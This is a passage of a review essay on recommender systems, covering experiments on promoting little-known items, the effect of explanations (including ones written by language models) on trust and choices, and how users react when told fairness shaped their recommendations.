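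Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, measured longer-term effects on a short-video service. They reserved places for fresh and tail videos in the same way, then counted how many succeeded after losing that help. Over three months, the treated half of the catalogue produced 48% more videos with over 10,000 later positive reactions, and 54% more with over ten million. Some of the extra successes came from creators who responded by making more videos. Still, many videos with almost no audience could evidently attract a very large one, and the system's scores had not revealed this.

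A second experiment tested whether users benefit from a larger stock of successful videos. For four weeks, the researchers hid a random part of the catalogue from each user in one group. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further when they hid more videos. The drop also grew over time. A model based on survey answers predicted which users were satisfied, and most of these users were not surveyed themselves. Because the researchers hid videos at random, they also hid hits, which may explain some of the drop. Enlarging the catalogue may not help as much as shrinking it hurts, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may level off.

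Their third experiment replaced the system's estimate of whether a user would finish a video with a random draw from a range around that estimate, without reserving any places. The range is wide for videos with little data, so these videos sometimes rank first. Over six weeks, positive reactions to recent videos rose by between 1.2% and 2.6%, depending on the video's age, and the number of satisfied daily users rose steadily. The researchers note that people on this service like new videos, which may not be true of people choosing a film for the evening.

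Later work has concentrated on choosing which unproven items should get exposure. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports a live test on a shelf of recently released shows, with success measured by minutes of listening or viewing over the next 60 days. Because a show is no longer new by the time those results arrive, the method updates its estimates from early signs of engagement. It raised 60-day activity per recommendation, apparently by moving exposure towards shows that people kept returning to. This serves users well but takes places from other new shows, which a rule guaranteeing every supplier minimum exposure would not allow.

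*Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) describes a test of more than 30 days on another short-video platform with billions of users. Gemini 1.5, a Google model that can process video, helped choose recommendations outside people's usual interests. Novelty and quality both improved over the existing models. A popular video counts as novel in such a test if the viewer has never watched anything on its topic, so the test doesn't measure tolerance for obscure items.

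Users with short histories may be the hardest to recommend unexpected items to. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) had language models compare lists with and without exploratory recommendations. For users with 10 past interactions, the models preferred the lists without them in 52% to 62% of cases. For users with 50, they preferred the exploratory lists in 61% to 73%. The paper warns that these judgments can't replace human ones, but the pattern fits the theoretical result that fairness can hurt new users the most. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) argues for starting from a new item, rather than a user, and looking for the users most likely to want it.

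Creators' long-run gains have received less attention. *PinEqualizer* (2026), which describes how Pinterest helps new content find an audience, lists long-term value to creators as a goal still to be added.

### What clicks leave out

*The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a two-month platform test in which every group had the same recommender, but some groups had a smaller supply of new and little-known posts. In those groups, views of these posts fell by only 1.2%, but ten-second views fell by 16.7% and completions by 19.0%. Time on established posts rose by 0.4%. The recommender presumably found poorer matches because it had fewer posts to choose from, and view counts alone would hardly have shown this.

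The result also affects how to read Google's trials. Splitting the catalogue between groups leaves each with fewer new videos, so the reserved place may have held weaker matches than it would with the whole catalogue available. If so, reserving a place may reduce viewing time by less than the 0.12% measured.

In both laboratory and field experiments, people saw noticeably more tail or new items without a large immediate loss. The 40 Spotify users got lists that were four-fifths tail songs, but only for one session each. The platform experiments lasted weeks or months but changed only a few places in a long stream. None of the experiments gave people a heavily tail-weighted list for months. People with mainstream tastes also remain largely untested, because the music study had none and Calibrated Popularity changes their lists least.

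People can also be more curious about recommendations without enjoying them more. In the electronic music study, the group that opened more playlists didn't like the music any better. At TV 2, clicks showed which titles caught people's interest, but the published results don't include how long people watched or whether they were glad they had. Clicks also wouldn't show whether viewers had started to trust the recommendations less.

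Platforms can ask users how satisfied they are. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender that learns from short questionnaires as well as from behaviour. In a seven-day live test, viewing time and questionnaire satisfaction improved. The test wasn't about tail items, but asking the same questions in a longer trial of places reserved for tail items would distinguish viewers who enjoyed an obscure film from those who only opened it.

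## Experiments that give or withhold an explanation

The 40 Spotify users in the experiment saw no explanation for any song. To test the claim about explanations, researchers have to keep the recommendation the same and change only the explanation. They have run such experiments since 2000, mostly with popular films.

### Early tests with films, music and art

Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) showed 78 users of the film site MovieLens recommendations with 21 different explanations and asked how likely they would be to see the film, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 4.5 without any added information and 5.25 with the most convincing explanation, a bar chart of the ratings that similar users had given the film. People also responded well to the system's record of past accuracy, to similar films they had rated and to a favourite actor. Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008), in *The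 effects of transparency on trust*, note that people found some of the explanations in this study, such as correlations between items, hard to understand and became less willing to accept the recommendation.

The two most convincing explanations, a bar chart of ratings and a record of past accuracy, suit popular films best. A tail film has too few ratings for a bar chart. A service could attach "our predictions for you have been right 80% of the time" to any film, since this requires no data on the film itself, but it would mislead on a tail film because the 80% would come mostly from better-known titles.

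Sinha and Swearingen (2002) studied five music recommenders and found that listeners liked recommendations more, and felt more confident about them, when they could see why the system had made them. The listeners judged for themselves which recommendations made sense, and the researchers did not give or withhold explanations. Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025), in *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, cite the study as a demonstration that transparency increases trust and satisfaction. But a song by a band much like a listener's favourite is easy to understand and to like with or without an explanation, so similarity to familiar music could also account for the result.

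Cramer's group compared people who got a reason with people who didn't. Their system recommended works from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam that shared features, such as artist, theme or period, with works the person had rated highly. It needed no ratings from other visitors, so it could explain an obscure print as easily as a Rembrandt. One version gave no reasons, another had a "why" link under each work that opened a list of the shared features, and the third showed the system's confidence as a percentage. Each of the 60 people chose six artworks for a short presentation about their own taste and then answered a questionnaire.

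| | No reason (22 people) | "Why" link (19) | Percentage (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of understanding the system (average out of 7) | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Recommended works among the six chosen (median) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Competence of the system (median out of 7) | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Intention to use the system again (median out of 7) | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The "why" link significantly increased people's feeling of understanding and the number of recommended works they chose, compared with the version without reasons. It did not significantly increase trust in the system (median 4.7 with the link and 4.2 without). When asked to imagine they had won a print, about half of each group said they would let the system shortlist three works rather than spend two minutes with a catalogue. Cramer and colleagues concluded that a reason can lead people to accept a particular recommendation without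 changing how they feel about the recommender.

The evidence for that split is weaker than it looks. Every median in the "why" column is higher than the one beside it, and with groups this small the tests would miss a medium-sized difference in trust more than half the time. The gain in acceptance is also less certain than it appears from its p-value of .013. That value comes from a one-tailed test, and the percentage group had the same median of two without a significant result. The researchers also excluded people who never opened the link from the "why" group, but applied no such filter to the other groups. This left the more curious people in the "why" group.

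The researchers also interviewed 21 of the participants about how the system worked and scored the accuracy of their answers. The "why" link improved actual understanding, but how well people thought they understood the system was unrelated to their scores (a correlation of .005). Questionnaires in this field that ask people how well they understand a system may therefore not measure their actual understanding.

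Trust also has several parts, and a single score can hide the differences between them. Wang and Benbasat, in *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce* (2007), built an adviser for people buying a digital camera and varied what it explained. Explaining how it got from the shopper's needs to a product raised people's belief that it was competent and that it acted in their interest. Giving reasons for its questions and its final choice raised only the belief that it acted in their interest. Advice on trade-offs, such as paying more for a better zoom, raised belief in its honesty. Of these beliefs, a fairness rule is most likely to weaken the belief that the system acts in the user's interest, because the rule serves someone else.

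### When a missing reason bothers people

Ge and colleagues warned, without offering data, that unexplained recommendations lead to distrust. Torkamaan, Barbu and Ziegler (2019) collected some data in *How Can They Know That?* They asked 171 people to read nine short scenarios about film, hotel and health recommendations and to rate from 1 to 5 how creepy each would feel. In some scenarios the recommendation was extremely accurate, in others it followed the person from one device or service to another, and in the rest its cause was unclear, as when someone chats about a subject and later gets a related recommendation.

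People rated the unclear cause as the creepiest feature in all three domains, with an overall average of 3.64. For films it averaged 3.47, while the other two features averaged about 2.5 and 2.6. People said a creepy recommendation would slightly lower their opinion of the platform and make them want more transparency, more control and, to a lesser degree, more explanation.

These scenarios fit a tail item only loosely. A recommendation that follows a conversation unsettles people because they suspect something was listening. An obscure documentary that a quota has moved up the list is unrelated to anything the viewer has just said or done, so it is more likely to seem random than intrusive. Randomness can also unsettle people, since some participants described feeling creeped out by recommendations that seemed to have an arbitrary reason. But the participants were remembering or imagining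 these situations, and the researchers never gave one group an explanation and withheld it from another.

An explanation can also feel creepy. Torkamaan and colleagues cite a study of online advertisements by Eslami and colleagues, in which people disliked both vague and very specific explanations. The specific ones probably made them realise how closely the company was tracking them. An explanation for recommending an obscure film may have to be specific, because its genre alone is a weak reason.

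Other experiments suggest that people want a reason mainly when something has gone wrong. *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* describes an experiment in which 227 people used a dating site that gave them as many matches as it had promised, more, or fewer. Some participants got a detailed explanation of the algorithm, some a brief one and some none. According to Penn State's account of the results, people who got the promised five matches trusted the system without an explanation. When the site gave more than it had promised, a simple explanation increased trust. When it gave fewer, people needed a detailed explanation to trust it.

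Kizilcec found something similar in 2016 with students whose coursework was graded by other students. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless it explained how it had calculated the grade. Too much information reduced their trust again.

If recommendations work the same way, the explanation claim depends on the taste claim. A viewer who enjoys an unexpected film has little need to know why it was recommended, but one who dislikes it may want a good explanation. The parallel is limited because students and dating-site users could see at once that they had got less than they expected, while a viewer usually discovers this an hour into the film, long after reading any explanation on the menu screen.

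### Reasons written by language models

Since 2024 most new experiments have used language models to write the explanations. *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes a study by Lubos and colleagues in which 97 people compared explanations written by a language model with simpler baseline ones. They preferred the model's explanations for their detail, creativity and background information, but this preference doesn't show whether people made better choices.

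The largest experiment, reported in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2026), had 759 American participants with an average age of 53. They ticked the films they had seen, then rated recommendations for films they had not. One group got no explanation. Another got a generic one of up to 100 words about the film, written by GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model. A third got a contextualised one of similar length that linked the film to others the person had watched. The generic text for *Interstellar* described a father and daughter and a journey through space, while the contextualised text compared the film with *Inception*, *Gladiator* and *Mad Max: Fury Road*.

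| Average rating out of 7 | No explanation | Generic | Contextualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Appeal and ease of choosing | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Help in judging the film | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Willingness to watch it | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

In the paper's simpler tests, contextualised explanations did significantly better than none in all four rows. Those tests treat 2,740 ratings as independent, although each person could give up to ten. Feng and colleagues then fitted a model that allows for repeated ratings by the same person. In that model, a contextualised explanation raised understanding and trust by 0.42 points and willingness to watch by 0.28. The gains in the middle two rows were no longer significant, and neither was the fall in willingness after a generic explanation. Feng and colleagues still write in the abstract that contextualised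 explanations better meet people's emotional needs, but in the discussion they write that the explanations fell short on those needs. Their 2025 preprint has the same averages and model estimates, from 2,716 ratings.

The group without explanations gave surprisingly high scores, averaging 4.94 on questions such as whether the text helped them understand the basis of the recommendation, although it gave no basis. They may have been rating a plot summary or being agreeable. Either way, people in this experiment didn't react badly to a missing reason, and an explanation raised scores only when it mentioned their own viewing.

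For user A's fishing-village drama, the generic text corresponds to the description of the film, and the contextualised text corresponds to the personal reason that hides the quota. In this experiment, only the personal reason made people want to watch, though the description is more honest.

The experiment doesn't show how that comparison would turn out for tail films. The recommendations began with ten films from IMDb's list of the 250 best-rated, so most people had probably heard of them. A description may add little to a famous title but a great deal to an unknown one. The two kinds of text also differed in style. The printed generic example calls *Interstellar* a "space burrito", and one participant found some of the wording over the top. Such jokes may have put people off, regardless of how useful a plain description would be.

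Thirty follow-up interviews help explain the numbers. A 20-year-old woman said that the link between a new film and ones she had already seen motivated her most. Others said that no explanation would get them to watch a film that wasn't their type. A 32-year-old man wasn't interested in the films recommended to him, but felt that he had understood why they weren't for him. The explanation had worked, even though he would score low on willingness to watch in the questionnaire.

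Feng and colleagues also point to a weakness in explanations that cite a person's viewing history. The system had data on which films people had watched but not on whether they liked them, and the language model tended to treat every watched film as one the person liked. Someone told "because you liked" about a film they hated can see that the system has misjudged them, and the researchers expect repeated errors like this to erode trust. Users with niche tastes may run into this more often, since recommenders already predict their ratings less accurately.

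Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, tested whether the source of an explanation matters to people. Their recommender described each user as a mixture of a few typical viewers, for instance 60% one type and 40% another, and predicted ratings from that mixture. A language model wrote some explanations from these workings and others from only the films the person had rated highly, which the recommender did not use directly when scoring a new film. The 326 participants rated all types of explanation well, with moderate differences between them. They evidently had no strong sense of which explanations reflected the system's workings. The catalogue held only 100 films, so the study offers little evidence about long-tail items.

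### Reasons for unfamiliar items

An explanation should matter more when the reader doesn't know the film. Silva and colleagues (2024) studied this with 94 people and film explanations written by ChatGPT. According to Manderlier and colleagues, whether personal or generic explanations worked better depended on how familiar the film was. Feng and colleagues report that personalising the text made it seem more helpful when the recommendation was less relevant, and more persuasive when confidence was low. Tail items added by a quota are often unfamiliar and lower in predicted relevance, so this experiment suggests that they would benefit most from personal explanations, but also that such explanations do most to persuade people to watch the films that suit them least.

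In *Skill-based Explanations for Serendipitous Course Recommendation* (2025), Chau, Yu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used the university's course recommender to suggest unexpected courses to 53 students, with or without an explanation based on skills. Software drew the skills from the course descriptions, so even a course with very few past students could have an explanation. The explanations increased students' interest, particularly in the most unexpected courses, and made them more confident in their decisions.

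This supports the idea that a believable reason can exist for recommending an item the user would never have looked for. It contradicts the stronger form of the explanation claim, that no convincing reason can be given for an unexpected item. But an unexpected course can still be popular, as a crowded introductory art history lecture would be for a physics student. A course also takes up most of a term, so students have more reason to read an explanation than someone choosing a song. The study measured students' interest and confidence when they were choosing, not whether those who enrolled were later glad they had. Its 53 participants are also too few to say much about how the effect differs between kinds of course.

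Spotify's evidence comes from its own service, and the company describes the result more cautiously than Meta does. Its research post says that explanations made users up to four times more likely to engage in some cases, and that niche content gained the most. If that holds in general, explanations would help tail items without displacing other items from the list.

The figure is a company's best case. "Up to" describes the largest gain among several, and the largest of several noisy results usually overstates the true effect. The post also doesn't give full details of the test, such as the group sizes, the engagement rate without explanations, and the result for every category Spotify tested. The starting rate matters because a large multiple of a low rate can still be a small gain. If 1 listener in 200 plays an unfamiliar artist without an explanation, a fourfold rise means that 4 in 200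 do. A hit that goes from 20 plays in 200 to 30 gains 10 plays, compared with 3 for the unfamiliar artist, though its rate rises by only 50%. Niche items could therefore have the largest multiple and still fall further behind popular items in plays.

Besides giving a reason, an explanation also takes up space on the screen and draws attention, and for a little-known artist it may be the only information shown. A fair comparison would show the other group a line of the same length that gives no reason, such as the artist's home town. Without that line, the experiment can't separate the effect of the reason from the effect of making people notice the recommendation.

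### Persuading people and informing them

People sometimes comply with a request because it comes with a reason, even an empty one. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) showed this at a university photocopier, where someone asked people waiting to let them copy five pages first. Without a reason, 60% agreed. With a real reason, being in a rush, 94% agreed, and with an empty one, "because I have to make copies", 93% did. When the request was for 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference. With it or with no reason, 24% agreed, compared with 42% for the real reason.

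If recommendations follow the same pattern, "because we think you'll love it" might be enough to get someone to play a song for 30 seconds but would do little to get them to watch a two-hour film or take a term-long course. The experiment by Feng's group fits this, since 100 words about a film made people more willing to watch it only when the words were also about them. Spotify's result concerns small commitments, where an empty reason is most likely to work. Adding a third condition with empty reasons would show how much of the fourfold rise depends on the explanation's content.

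Ahmad and colleagues came across a related effect in 2025. Their 129 participants, most under 35, each rated eight explanations for popular films on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the explanations gave three attractive features, and the other half gave two followed by a mild drawback, such as graphic violence in *Inglourious Basterds*.

| Average rating out of 5 | Only good points | Good points and a drawback |
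|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.38 | 3.02 |
| Trust | 3.31 | 2.99 |
| Understanding why the film is recommended | 3.80 | 3.48 |
| Having enough information to judge it | 3.44 | 3.18 |

People gave higher ratings to the text that left out the film's drawback, even on whether it gave them enough information. The drawback's position may be part of the reason, since it always came last and one participant reported losing interest every time an explanation ended on a negative. The researchers had also asked people to judge the style of the text rather than the film, and the experiment had no condition without an explanation. Still, the ratings for "enough information" seem to rise with how appealing the text is, so a service that oversold an obscure film would score higher on the same questionnaires.

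The printed explanations also told participants that the film's features matched films they had watched before. This claim had no personal basis, because the researchers had no viewing histories and used the same texts for everyone. In the earlier experiment by Wardatzky's group, too, people gave the highest marks to explanations that a language model had written without any facts about the user. Some researchers make explanations persuasive on purpose. Manderlier's group told its language model to spark curiosity, express measured enthusiasm and avoid mentioning the matrix factorisation that had produced the recommendation.

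To test whether an explanation informs people, an experiment has to ask for their opinion again once they know the item. Bilgic and Mooney (2005) had people rate a book from the explanation alone, then look at the book itself and rate it again. An explanation that helps people judge should produce two similar ratings. A chart of similar readers' ratings, the type of explanation that did best in the test by Herlocker's group, led people to rate books higher before seeing them than after. Explanations based on the book's content, or on the reader's own past ratings, brought the two ratings closer together. Cramer and colleagues write that Bilgic and Mooney wanted explanations to help people assess a recommendation accurately, not only to promote it.

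That is encouraging for tail items, which depend mostly on these two kinds of explanation. These explanations may convince fewer people to try an obscure book, but those who do are less likely to feel misled.

Overselling could do particular harm to a tail item. Suppose a service shows the fishing-village drama to 1,000 people without explaining why. Fifty watch it and 40 of them like it. With a very persuasive explanation, 200 watch it and 90 like it. The director has four times the audience, and 50 more people have found a film they enjoy. But 110 viewers are disappointed instead of 10, and the share who like the film falls from 80% to 45%. At the next retraining, the recommender learns from those ratings and lowers the film's predicted relevance for everyone, including the people it would have suited. The same ratings would barely change the predictions for a hit that already has a million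 ratings.

The disappointed viewers may also trust the next explanation less, but none of these experiments followed people long enough to test this. Cramer's group sent its participants another questionnaire after eight weeks, but they had used the system for only one session. Penn State's result suggests that a system that falls short has to give more detailed explanations to keep people's trust, and this would include a system whose explanation persuaded someone to watch a poor match.

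A service could encourage people to try unknown items while still giving honest reasons, for example by admitting that it is less sure about them. The evidence on this is mixed. The percentages in the museum experiment had no significant effect on acceptance or on how competent people thought the system was. Cramer and colleagues also describe a test by McNee and colleagues (2003) of a film recommender that marked risky recommendations. Users were more satisfied when they saw the marks, except for experienced users, who became less satisfied after the researchers taught them what the marks meant.

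### The missing combination

To test the explanation claim directly, an experiment would have to vary both how popular the item is and whether it comes with a reason, and almost no experiments do. Ungruh and colleagues varied the popularity of songs but not the reasons. Feng's and Ahmad's groups varied the reasons but used well-known films. Herlocker's group and the museum researchers didn't sort their items by popularity. The Berkeley study varied the reason and looked at how unexpected the course was, which is related to popularity but different from it. Spotify reports results for niche content, so it presumably has the comparison, but it hasn't published the full figures.

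Laboratory studies have trouble filling the gap because the effects are small. In the experiment by Feng's group, a contextualised explanation raised willingness to watch by 0.28 points, with about 250 people in each group. If the true effect were 0.56 points for tail films and 0.28 for popular ones, an experiment with a separate group for each combination of film popularity and explanation would need more than 3,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having each person rate both popular and obscure films would reduce that number considerably, as would comparing films at the two ends of the catalogue, where the effects probably differ most.

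Such an experiment would also need a definition of a good outcome before it starts. If the explanation leads more people to play the obscure film, the supplier gains. To test whether users benefit, researchers could check, as Bilgic and Mooney did with books, whether people who chose the film because of the explanation rate it as highly after watching it as they did before.

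## What users say and do when told that fairness shaped their recommendations

The explanations in those experiments described the item or the user's own history, and none mentioned a rule that serves suppliers. Disclosing such a rule may win users' approval, but it may also make them suspicious. Research on how users react consists mostly of interviews and small studies of films and music.

### Thirty students and a microlending site

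Platforms reveal little about how they choose recommendations, so people form their own theories. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes how users act on these theories when they try to improve what a platform shows them. If someone's theory leaves out fairness, they may assume a long-tail item reflects an error about their tastes and try to correct it, even though the item was recommended for fairness.

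For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), Sonboli, Smith and colleagues interviewed 30 students at a large American state university. The 18 women and 12 men were aged 18 to 32, and half studied computing or a related subject. The students first talked about recommenders they had used and what fairness might mean for them. The researchers then asked what a helpful explanation would look like if Kiva, a non-profit microlending site, recommended borrowers and corrected the recommendations for fairness.

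Some students had a fairly accurate idea of how recommenders work. One guessed that if many people who buy a hammock also buy a sleeping bag, the site will recommend the sleeping bag to the next hammock buyer, which is close to how item-based filtering works. But very few had considered that a recommender could be unfair to the people whose items it recommends. After a short discussion, many said that this kind of fairness mattered to them. One student said that people who sell on Amazon or put music on Spotify probably start at a disadvantage compared with those who are already big. Most were still unsure how a fairness goal would change their own recommendations.

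Most also wanted the company to describe its fairness goals somewhere, and one suggested the "about us" page. Several wanted to know when a site was using fairness-aware recommendations, so they could choose between those and purely personal ones. One student called fairness-aware recommendation "manipulative in some sort of way" and wanted the site to say briefly that it had changed its algorithm, then show the whole list without singling out any item. Another liked that Spotify gives new releases their own playlist, and didn't want a fairness goal applied across the whole platform in a way that made users feel they had no choice.

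Sonboli and colleagues refer to "many" or "several" students without giving counts, and they quote only one who used the word "manipulative". The interviews therefore show that some people object, but not how common the objection is.

From the interviews, the researchers drew three requirements for an explanation of a fairness-aware system:

1. It should define the fairness objective, for example by describing how the system affects suppliers.
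2. It should not push users into a decision, even a fair one, and could let them choose personalised recommendations instead.
3. It should give the motivation, such as the problem the company wants to correct or the values behind its choice.

The last two requirements can be hard to meet at once. Many students wanted to know why Kiva borrowers in a particular area get too little funding and how lending to them could help. Explaining this would provide the motivation needed for the third requirement, but next to a borrower's photograph the explanation would also be an appeal for money. The same text on a general page about the site would put less pressure on the lender, though fewer people would read it.

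The researchers warn that their findings may not apply beyond young internet users. The students may have agreed with the interviewer out of politeness or wanted to seem generous when discussing Kiva, a charity that helps poor borrowers. People might care less about suppliers in settings such as food delivery, where less is at stake. Kiva also avoids most of the problem of matching users' tastes, since lenders don't have to experience a loan the way viewers experience a film. The students discussed an imaginary recommender, so none of them gave up anything for fairness.

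### What people call fair

*User Perception of Fairness-Calibrated Recommendations* (Alves, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment on films. The 500 participants were recruited mostly through a Brazilian book review site, and over 95% were women. Each person rated at least seven films, got ten recommendations and chose one film to watch later.

Some participants got the recommender's unchanged list. For others, the researchers adjusted the list to match the mix of popular and obscure films, or of expensive and cheap ones, that the person had rated, which replaced about two films in ten. Half the groups also saw a notice above the list saying it might include some lesser-known films, some with smaller budgets, or both. The researchers left the word "fairness" out of the notice to avoid steering people's answers. The 430 people who passed an attention check then rated from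 1 to 7 whether the recommendations were "generally fair".

| Average fairness rating | Without notice | With notice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged list | 5.54 | 6.12 |
| Calibrated for budget | 5.53 | 5.98 |
| Calibrated for popularity | 5.97 | 5.76 |

The notice raised the rating most on the unchanged list. The wording was not exactly false, because almost any list "may" include a lesser-known film, but people credited the system with a correction it hadn't made. A company could therefore look fairer by adding such a notice without changing its ranking.

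Alves and colleagues conclude that calibration did not measurably affect perceived fairness unless the system explained it. Their averages fit this conclusion only for budget. Calibrating for popularity raised the fairness rating significantly even without an explanation, and users who also saw the explanation gave slightly lower ratings than those who didn't. The pattern may also be partly due to chance. The researchers compared the groups on 15 questions. If the answers were independent and the groups did not really differ, at least one p-value as low as the fairness question's .01 would occur about one time in seven.

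The notice had no visible effect on what people chose. Among those whose lists matched their popularity mix, 19% without the notice and 20% with it picked a film that calibration had added. These films made up about the same share of the list. Satisfaction and perceived quality didn't differ significantly between the groups either. However, every participant saw an indication of each film's popularity and budget, so those without the notice had much of the same information. The site also offered only films from the middle and tail of the catalogue for rating. People could search for others, but this selection probably made their tastes look more obscure than they were.

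The researchers also asked participants to describe in writing what would make a film recommender fair. The question suggested no criteria, though participants had already answered one about how popular the recommended films were. Many couldn't say. Among those who could, the most common theme was that the recommendations should match their own preferences, and a few complained about lists limited to well-known films or major studios. When the researchers then asked directly whether it was fair to recommend less popular films occasionally, the average answer was about 6.5 out of 7. Like the students, these participants readily supported fairness to suppliers when asked directly, though few had raised it themselves. Because the most common idea of fairness was a match with one's own preferences, a high fairness rating in a questionnaire may only show that people thought the list suited them.

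### What people choose after seeing a label

People can approve of fairness in a questionnaire without choosing differently. *Perceptions of Fairness and its Impact on User Choices in Music Recommendation* (Khan, Herder and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 people living in the Netherlands to rank 20 songs by personal preference. Eight were mainstream hits. The other twelve were three each of songs by women, songs popular in the queer community, rock from the 1970s, and songs in Dutch, French or German. The participants then sorted the songs into these categories themselves and compared their answers with the researchers'. Finally, they saw their own ranking again with each song's category marked, and they could change the order.

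Twenty-four people did not change their rankings, and the other four made small changes. The researchers attribute this to people's reluctance to revise a decision they have already made, and they advise showing fairness information before people choose. The instructions also help to explain the result, because participants were asked to rank songs by taste, and learning that a woman sings a song is no reason to like it more. One participant wrote that sorting music by the artist's attributes was generally useless.

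The researchers also chose hits so that participants would know as many of the songs as possible. The result may therefore not hold for obscure songs. A label adds little for someone who has heard "Despacito" many times, but it may be the only information a listener has about an unknown song. The labels also gave participants no reason to help the artists, who included stars such as Lady Gaga with little need for more exposure.

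Labels had more influence in studies where people were still choosing songs. Dinnissen, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Fairness and Diversity in User Choices*, asked 18 people to think aloud while making a playlist and seeing information about its fairness and diversity. The information helped them reflect, but they chose songs by taste, sometimes in conflict with the values they expressed. Khan, Herder and Kaya (2025), in *Effects of Representation Nudges on the Perception of Playlist Recommendations*, studied labels that marked songs as representing minority groups. People appreciated the labels if they saw the group as a minority that needs attention. Some changed their playlists, particularly when the change also suited their taste.

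If this holds more widely, a label can sway a listener's choice between two songs they like about equally, but it can't make up for a poor match. Who benefits also matters. Calling an item "little-known" doesn't give a reason to help its maker, since an unpopular song may come from a struggling newcomer or from a wealthy star's forgotten album.

### Labels on shops and restaurants

The strongest evidence that labels change behaviour comes from restaurants. Aneja, Luca and Reshef (2025), in *The Benefits of Revealing Race*, studied a feature that made Black-owned restaurants easier to identify on an online platform. Labelled restaurants got more online traffic, calls, orders and visits, and a larger share of their reviews came from white customers. The effects were stronger in areas with more support for the Democratic Party and less implicit racial bias.

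The platform was Yelp, which introduced the label at the height of the Black Lives Matter movement. The timing alone can't explain the effect. According to WashU's *Research reveals corporate strategy to support Black-owned businesses, avoid backlash* (2025), nearly 10% of the labelled businesses joined more than a year after the launch and gained about as much as the others. The furniture site Wayfair ran a similar campaign in 2023, and its Black suppliers also gained engagement and revenue.

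These diners saw the label before they chose, and many of them wanted to support Black-owned businesses, which the label helped them find. A quota moves an item up everyone's list, whether or not the user shares the aim. The label's success therefore suggests that some customers will act on a fairness goal they believe in, but it can't show how people react when a platform has already acted for them.

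A label can also change what people expect of the product. *The Effects of Online Social Identity Signals on Retailer Demand* reports an experiment with real profiles of Black-owned restaurants in Chicago, in which a label showing the owner's race raised expectations of quality and popularity, mostly among Black and Democratic-leaning participants. Kim and Liu (2025) suggest in *When Good Intentions Backfire* that such markers may remind other customers of their biases and affect how good they expect the products to be. A notice that a film was recommended because few people have seen it might lower viewers' expectations, since they could conclude that it wasn't good enough to be recommended otherwise.

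### When openness looks like a tactic

No study here tested whether disclosing a fairness quota lowers trust in a live service. The closest study, *I will never pay for this* (2025), describes how participants reacted to an imaginary website that asked visitors either to pay or to accept tracking and was open about its data practices. Some suspected that the site was exaggerating the risks of tracking to make them pay, and eventually left. Viewers told that a streaming service promotes little-known films for fairness might similarly suspect that the real reason is that those films are cheaper to license.

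People are also poor judges of what persuades them. *Investigating the efficacy of persuasive strategies on promoting fair recommendations* (2022), a master's thesis, tested persuasive messages that accompanied songs by new artists. Listeners were more satisfied with songs that came with explanations, but their beliefs about which messages had influenced them matched their ratings only 38.25% of the time. If they were sorting messages into those that worked and those that didn't, guessing would have been right about half the time. They most underestimated the effect of messages about scarcity on their ratings.

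This makes the second requirement from the student interviews, that explanations avoid manipulation, hard to check. Asking users whether they feel manipulated can't establish that they aren't. A better check, which Bilgic and Mooney used for books, is whether people still like the item once they know it.

### Letting listeners set the controls

Some of the students wanted to decide how much fairness they got. Khan, Nieuwkoop and Masthoff tried this in *User-Driven Fairness in Music Recommendations* (2025) with 42 people in the Netherlands aged 19 to 25. Each person picked ten favourite songs and set four sliders, which all started at the midpoint of 50. One ran from niche to popular songs, and the others from similar to diverse in artist gender, artist nationality and genre. An OpenAI language model then recommended ten songs from a prompt containing the favourites and slider settings.

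On seven-point scales, participants rated the system's added value between about 5.5 and 6, their sense of control at about 5.5, and its fairness at about 5. They rated their usual music services at about 3.5 for fairness and control together. People who felt more in control tended to find the system fairer, with a correlation of 0.84.

The researchers conclude that the sliders improved people's experience, but they had no group that used the same system without sliders. The study instead compared a new prototype, which participants had just tried in person with the researchers, with their general impression of services they use every day. It measured added value rather than satisfaction in the strict sense. It also didn't check whether the ten songs matched the settings, so some participants may have felt in control of a recommender that barely responded to them. People can credit a system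 with fairness it hasn't provided, as the notice on the unchanged film lists showed.

Listeners cared much more about genre than about popularity. All but one participant considered genre important, compared with about two-thirds for popularity. The average genre slider setting was 22, well towards songs in the same genre, while the average popularity setting was 45, only slightly towards niche songs. Popularity settings varied widely among the people who considered it important, so that average probably combines some who wanted more hits with others who wanted fewer. Nationality mattered least, and many people left its slider where it was.

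The controls were meant to let listeners choose more fairness and diversity, but on genre, the one dimension nearly everyone cared about, listeners mostly asked for less variety. It is sensible for listeners to set a slider to suit their own taste, but suppliers of tail items can't rely on those choices to give their items more exposure.

### Disclosure, user control or silence

A platform that wants to promote tail items can re-rank silently, tell users about it, or let them decide. The argument for re-ranking silently is that it protects suppliers and seems to do users little harm. The 40 Spotify users in the laboratory test were about as satisfied when four-fifths of the songs in a list were tail songs, and nobody told them why those songs were there. Silence also avoids the risk that a label lowers expectations. Platforms already adjust their rankings for many purposes without announcing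 each one, and a user who enjoys a song may not care how it was chosen.

However, saying nothing leaves users with the wrong idea of why an item was recommended. Suppose user A sees the fishing-village drama, assumes the reason is that A liked *Manchester by the Sea*, and marks it "not interested". The recommender may then lower the scores of other quiet dramas that A would have enjoyed. Saying nothing also works only if nobody finds out, and the student who called the practice manipulative would probably object more after learning about it from a news story.

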